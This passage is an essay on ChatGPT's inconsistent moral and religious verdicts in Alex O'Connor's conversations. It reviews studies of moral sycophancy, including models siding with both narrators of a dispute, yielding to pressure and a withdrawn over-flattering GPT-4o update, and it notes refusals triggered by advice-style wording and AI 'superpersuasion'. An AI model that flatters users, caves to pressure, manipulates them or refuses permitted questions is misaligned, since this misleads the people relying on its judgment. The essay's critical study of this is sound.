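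Her other example is better. ChatGPT said that misgendering all AI researchers would be wrong but a lesser evil than the annihilation of all life. When she asked about misgendering only the researchers who are not transgender, it said that even preventing a nuclear explosion wouldn't justify it. The second group is part of the first, so the smaller wrong should have been easier to justify. One nuclear explosion is less than the end of all life, but that difference seems unlikely to explain the reversal.

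Her remedy has a serious practical problem, as she admits, because no set of rules reliably identifies an ethical question. Someone who asks how to tell an elderly parent that they can't live at home any more is asking for both practical help and moral advice. A chatbot that refused to answer would be useless, and one that also refused to say that slavery is wrong would be worse. Her argument is stronger against giving confident verdicts on contested cases than against answering ethical questions at all. A chatbot could set out the considerations for and against pulling the lever without doing the user's thinking for them.

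In *Trolley Problems and AI*, Holbo (2023) had already made fun of a Daily Beast article for assuming that nobody should ever let ChatGPT's output influence them. An argument doesn't get worse because a chatbot produced it, and readers can check its premises. This is a good reply for readers who do check, but Lopatto's teenager may remember only the chatbot's conclusion.

### "It's a fact that God exists"

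O'Connor's other conversation of 2025 shows how little a chatbot's conclusion can be worth. He used the argument from contingency, which starts from things that exist but might not have existed. Such things need an explanation outside themselves, the argument goes, and the explanations must end in something that exists necessarily. Schumacher (2025), in *ChatGPT says it's a fact that God exists*, quotes long parts of the exchange. O'Connor asked ChatGPT to stick to facts and began with his microphone. The reasoning ran roughly as follows:

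1. The microphone is contingent, so something explains its existence.
2. An endless chain of contingent causes would have no source of causal power, so something necessary must exist.
3. The universe began about 13.8 billion years ago, so the necessary thing is not the universe.
4. The necessary thing brought about the universe through its own will.
5. The usual name for such a being is God.

ChatGPT concluded that God's existence was "factually supported", and when O'Connor asked whether the trail of facts had led to God as a matter of fact, it said yes.

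Several of these steps are not facts in the sense O'Connor had asked for. ChatGPT had at first said that a chain of explanations might continue through contingent events, but it later ruled this out and insisted that the conclusion was more than a popular philosophical view. Critics since David Hume have replied that if each member of a chain is caused by the one before, nothing is left to explain. Defenders answer that we can still ask why the chain exists at all. Their answer relies on the principle of sufficient reason, which states that whatever exists has an explanation. Philosophers disagree about whether that principle is true, so a chatbot sticking to facts should have stopped there.

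The third step is just as uncertain, because the Big Bang theory describes how the universe expanded from a hot, dense state, and whether anything came before is an open question. O'Connor knows these arguments well. He debated the argument from contingency with the Christian apologist Cameron Bertuzzi in 2018, according to Premier Unbelievable. In May 2026 he debated William Lane Craig, the philosopher best known for defending the Kalam argument, and Premier Unbelievable (2026) reports that he challenged Craig on whether the universe had a beginning. He did not challenge the same premise with ChatGPT because it led to the conclusion he wanted.

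Craig discussed the conversation on his Reasonable Faith podcast, in *AI and the Argument From Contingency Part One* and a second part that asks whether AI can accurately uncover facts about God. According to Crisis Magazine, he noticed that ChatGPT had assumed the principle of sufficient reason and left no room for brute facts, which have no explanation. He also approved of its claim that the necessary being has a will. Craig's argument for this claim goes back to the medieval Muslim theologian al-Ghazali. He argues that a mechanical cause that had always existed would have produced the universe from all eternity or not at all, so a universe with a beginning needs an agent who freely chose to start it. The argument leaves out causes that work by chance. For example, a radioactive atom decays without any choice being made, at a moment that nothing seems to determine.

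Schumacher argues that ChatGPT's answer supports belief in God because ChatGPT was only reasoning from facts. But a valid argument can reach a false conclusion if its premises are false. Roll to Disbelieve (2025), a blog by a former Christian, replies that O'Connor's strict rules led ChatGPT to its conclusion and that he could have done the same for ghosts. The blogger adds that ghosts have far less apologetics behind them. This difference is important because ChatGPT had centuries of polished theistic argument to draw on, and O'Connor's questions prompted it to give those arguments without the objections. The blog also says that O'Connor made the video to expose ChatGPT's limits, which is plausible but is the blogger's inference.

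ChatGPT's agreement is evidence for a claim only to the extent that ChatGPT is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose that ChatGPT, questioned this skilfully, would accept 90% of sound arguments and 85% of equally famous unsound ones. Its agreement would then multiply the odds that an argument is sound by 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06. These numbers are invented, but O'Connor's record of getting ChatGPT to agree with him suggests that the true ratio is close to one. We would learn more from an objection that ChatGPT raised unprompted, or a premise that it refused to grant under pressure.

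Craig seems to accept much of this, since he warned that AI aggregates and does not think, but he was excited by its influence. One of his students had told him that middle schoolers regularly ask AI whether God exists, and that it answers that belief is the most logical position. Craig said he had always wanted to influence culture towards Christ but "never dreamed this might be accomplished through shaping AI".

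## Where the inconsistency comes from: the model, the questioner or human intuition

O'Connor doesn't seem to have said publicly, in his own voice, whether ChatGPT's contradictions mirror ours. His dialogues suggest that they do, since many viewers who laugh at ChatGPT for being certain about saving a drowning child but relaxed about donating to prevent malaria would have given the same answers.

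His writing about AI concerns a different worry, that machines will persuade us. In *We're Not Ready for Artificial General Intelligence*, his introduction to a podcast episode with the philosopher William MacAskill, he describes "superpersuasion", in which an AI system knows its listeners well enough to answer their every objection. He credits the warning to MacAskill. Much weaker systems already have some influence. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026), by Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, describes a 2023 study in which Krügel and colleagues showed 767 participants ChatGPT's advice on trolley dilemmas. The advice was inconsistent, but it still shifted participants' judgments more than they realized.

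### What each explanation predicts

ChatGPT may contradict itself because it has no stable moral views, because it gives way to whoever is asking, or because it has learned human intuitions accurately, including the ones that conflict.

If the chatbot has no stable views, repeating a question or changing an irrelevant word should often change its answer, and in no particular direction. If it gives way to the questioner, someone arguing the other side should get the opposite answer. If it copies human intuitions, its answer on each case should be steady, but its answers on different cases should conflict in the same places as ours.

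The inconsistency in the dinner conversation probably comes partly from each source. ChatGPT distinguished the pond from the charity, as most people do, before O'Connor pressed it, and gave up the distinction only under questioning. Its shifting statements about whether it has moral beliefs look more like the lack of a settled view.

### Telling both sides they are right

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models side with whoever is telling the story. It used 1,591 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had sided with the poster in every case. GPT-4o rewrote each story from the other party's point of view, and each model judged both versions, answering only that the narrator was or wasn't in the wrong. A model that cleared both narrators counted as morally sycophantic. On average,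 11 models cleared both in 48% of the pairs. The rate was 40% for GPT-4o, 22% for GPT-5, and 15% for both Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash.

A model that is lenient with everybody also gets a high score, so this doesn't measure flattery alone. If a model ignored the stories and cleared 70% of narrators at random, it would clear both sides in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the pairs, which is about the average the researchers found. They also rewrote the stories in the third person, so that the user was no longer the person being judged. GPT-4o's rate fell only from 40% to 35%, and the rate for a large Llama model, made by Meta, barely changed. That suggests leniency, although the rewritten stories may have kept their slant towards the original narrator.

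The automated rewriting also introduced errors. Wang (2026), in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, found that 52% of the flipped stories had lost important details. If a rewritten story leaves out what the wrongdoer did, a model may be right to clear both narrators. Keeping only the faithful rewrites cut the measured rate by 13 percentage points, though it remained substantial.

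The same model can also behave very differently depending on how people reach it. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, ran the test on 1,000 pairs in May 2026, using both the ordinary chat websites and the interfaces that companies provide for developers. These are the shares of pairs in which each model cleared both sides:

| Model | Chat website | Developer interface |
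|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 45% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38% | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43% | 82% |

Researchers mostly test models through the developer interface, so their figures may understate what ordinary users of ChatGPT encounter. Klem and Peters couldn't tell which feature of the websites causes the difference. They suggest that DeepSeek's reversal may partly reflect its Chinese origins, but this is hard to believe because both of its figures come from the same Chinese company. The results are also snapshots, since OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model while Klem and Peters were still collecting data.

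In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users. That update can't explain GPT-4o's 40%, because Cheng and colleagues tested a version from November 2024. They found a possible cause in preference training. In three collections of rated answers to requests for advice, 38% of the answers raters preferred validated the user's feelings, against 33% of those they rejected. The gap is small, but a model trained on thousands of such comparisons could learn from it.

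It would be a mistake, however, to treat O'Connor's results as more of the same.

ELEPHANT measures whether a model protects the user's self-image, which ChatGPT hardly did when it told O'Connor that he had a duty to give up his dinner. It gave way to his argument and went against what he said he wanted. A model can give way to users' arguments without protecting their self-image. Gemini was the least sycophantic model in ELEPHANT, but an earlier study of how readily models abandon their answers when users disagree had ranked it the most sycophantic.

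### Giving way to an argument

In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), a study of long conversations between people and language models, step-by-step reasoning like O'Connor's was the tactic people used most, and it changed the model's response 41% of the time. People and models both shifted less as the conversations went on. O'Connor, however, got his biggest concessions late, perhaps because he built each question on an answer ChatGPT had already given.

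Changing your mind in response to a good argument is reasonable, so a high rate of change isn't bad in itself. We need to know whether models respond more to good pressure than to bad. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested nine models by telling them that experts or most people favoured a particular answer, without giving reasons. On factual questions, the models corrected 40% of their wrong answers when pushed towards the right one, and abandoned 32% of their right answers when pushed away from them. On moral questions both figures were about 37%, so the models seemed unable to distinguish helpful pressure from harmful pressure.

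The moral half of this experiment has a problem. Before any pressure, the models agreed with the test's official moral answers only 50.3% of the time, about what chance would produce on questions with two options. If a model's first answers are unrelated to the official ones, pressure towards the official answer is no different for the model from pressure away from it, so we would expect equal rates of switching. GPT-4o also resisted pressure much better than the average suggests, switching in only 13% to 15% of moral cases. It may be fairly good at resisting bare appeals to authority and still give way to O'Connor, who offered it reasons.

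O'Connor was also the only person talking to the chatbot. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) reports how often GPT-4o changed its verdict on 77 dilemmas under different mixes of support and opposition. When three parties responded to its verdict, agreement from even one of them cut the odds of a switch by a factor of about 70 compared with unanimous opposition. A second guest defending the anniversary dinner might have changed the outcome of O'Connor's video more than a newer model would have.

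### Are there stable values underneath?

Nokhiz and colleagues found contradictions even when a model was supposed to be reasoning within one ethical theory. They put three versions of each moral question to three models, translated the answers into formal logic and compared them in pairs. The share of contradictory pairs ranged from almost zero to 78%, depending on the theory and the scenario. But the versions differed slightly in moral emphasis as well as wording, so some answers arguably should have differed. The models were also much smaller than the ones behind ChatGPT.

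Larger models' answers don't look random. When Klem and Peters repeated their questions three times on the chat websites, in 91% of cases they got the same result for a pair of stories every time. Point of view makes a bigger difference than chance. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests on 2,939 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum. In 37.9% of them, the verdict stayed the same after small edits to the text but flipped when the researchers changed the point of view. The flips were concentrated in ambiguous cases, where we would also expect people to waver.

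The wording of the question probably explains some of ChatGPT's behaviour in the trolley problem. According to *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026), GPT-4o had appeared reluctant to sacrifice one person for five because the question "Should I...?" triggered safety refusals. When asked whether pulling the lever is morally permissible, all four OpenAI models in the study converged on the utilitarian answer. O'Connor may therefore have run into a restriction on giving advice rather than a moral objection to pulling the lever.

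The main case for stable values is *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika and colleagues. They asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and checked whether a single ranking could account for the choices. The larger models were more coherent, with fewer cycles in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Some of the rankings were disturbing, such as GPT-4o valuing lives in some countries above lives in others. But a forced choice can't record indifference, so a slight lean caused by the format can look like a firm preference. A model could also rank outcomes coherently and still contradict itself about duties, because O'Connor's children are equally badly off in the pond and on the video feed, and he changed the rescuer's relation to them.

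### The human pattern

People's verdicts on different trolley cases conflict predictably. When Awad and colleagues (2020) surveyed 70,000 people in 42 countries, 81% accepted sacrificing one person in the lever case, but only 51% did in the footbridge case. Models' verdicts follow a similar pattern. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five leading models all called pulling the lever permissible, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated its confidence at only three out of five. The OpenAI models that agreed about the lever gave much more varied answers about the footbridge, often refusing to answer or rejecting the push.

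This is weak evidence that models reproduce human intuitions. The trolley problem appears in many textbooks and articles, so a model could learn the standard answers without learning whatever makes people give them. Less famous cases would be a better test.

The evidence that distance affects moral judgment is mixed even for people. In *Moral Tribes* (2013), the psychologist Joshua Greene describes an experiment by Jay Musen about helping the victims of a typhoon. When participants imagined being there, 68% said they had a duty to help, compared with 34% when they imagined being at home while a friend showed them the scene live by smartphone. But Nagel and Waldmann (2013) found that distance itself made no difference once they controlled for things that usually go with it, such as how directly people learn of the need.

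Musen's second case is a lot like O'Connor's video feed, and there ChatGPT was firmer than most people, calling the rescue a "clear moral imperative". The comparison is rough because O'Connor's button was free and certain to work. Still, ChatGPT doesn't seem to treat distance as a reason in itself, since it stopped appealing to distance as soon as O'Connor tested the point.

Models can also exaggerate human tendencies. Omission bias means judging harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm allowed by not acting. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found a stronger omission bias in language models than in a sample of Americans. A model that simply copied people would have a bias of about the same size as theirs. Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice, an effect that Kim and Flanigan also note. Cheung and her colleagues compared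 models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training was the likely source of these biases. That makes sense if raters and developers are more upset by a chatbot that recommends doing harm than by one that recommends doing nothing.

The newer models' agreement about the lever suggests this bias may have weakened, but one famous case isn't enough to establish that. In the dinner conversation, ChatGPT kept telling O'Connor to act, which also doesn't fit a simple preference for inaction.

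### What does a chatbot's verdict express?

If moral statements express attitudes, as O'Connor believes, it's unsurprising that our verdicts conflict. A child drowning in front of us upsets us more than a statistic about malaria, and our feelings need not follow a principle. It's less clear what ChatGPT expresses when it says we must save the child.

ChatGPT's verdict may work like a printed condolence card, which has no feelings but can still express the sympathy of whoever sends it. It is hard to identify a sender in this case, though, because the writers of the training text, the raters and OpenAI all contributed to the answer, but none of them chose to send it to O'Connor.

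Another possibility depends on what counts as an attitude. O'Connor's "Grr!" suggests a felt emotion, which ChatGPT denies having. In Blackburn's broader notion, attitudes also show in what someone chooses, encourages and forbids. A machine could conceivably have such attitudes without feeling anything. Whether it does would depend partly on how it behaves, so the studies of sycophancy are relevant. If a chatbot condemns an act when the victim describes it but excuses the same act when the culprit describes it, it is hard to credit the chatbot with a settled attitude towards the act.

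Emotivism also creates a difficulty for O'Connor's own method, because he used moral sentences as premises. His step from $10 to $200 amounts to this argument:

1. If giving the $10 is obligatory, then giving the $200 is obligatory.
2. Giving the $10 is obligatory.
3. So giving the $200 is obligatory.

The argument looks valid. On an emotivist reading, the second line expresses something like "Keeping the $10! Grr!" But the first line contains the same words, "giving the $10 is obligatory", and a miser who thinks neither gift is a duty could accept that line without disapproving of keeping the $10. So the words don't express disapproval there. If they mean different things in the two lines, the argument relies on an ambiguity and shouldn't be valid.

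Philosophers call this the Frege–Geach problem because Peter Geach developed it from Gottlob Frege's work on logic. O'Connor spent more than 15 minutes on it in his interview with Blackburn, in a chapter titled "Emotivism's Biggest Objection". The two share a deflationary view of truth, which lets them call the second line true but doesn't explain what those words mean after "if".

Blackburn's reply is part of his quasi-realism, which tries to show how people who only express attitudes could be justified in talking as if there were moral facts. In *Spreading the Word* (1984), he suggests that a moral conditional expresses an attitude towards combinations of attitudes. Accepting the first line means disapproving of anyone who condemns keeping the $10 but doesn't condemn keeping the $200. Someone who accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion then has the combination of attitudes that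 they disapprove of. Blackburn intends this clash of attitudes to take the place of a contradiction.

Crispin Wright objected that this is the wrong sort of fault. A person who has a combination of attitudes they disapprove of is failing to live up to their own standards, like a smoker who disapproves of smoking. That may be a moral failing, but accepting the premises and denying the conclusion looks like a failure of logic.

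Blackburn later revised his account so that accepting the conditional commits you to either giving up the claim about the $10 or accepting the one about the $200. Ordinary factual conditionals work the same way, so doing neither is no longer a specifically moral fault. This version fits O'Connor's conversation better because it lets you withdraw the verdict on the $10, an option his yes-or-no questions left out. Critics still ask why attitudes, which aren't true or false, should follow such rules.

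If moral inconsistency is a clash between attitudes or commitments, and ChatGPT has neither, then its conflicting sentences don't make it morally inconsistent. They are still a problem for the person asking, who can't both spend the $200 on dinner and give it away.
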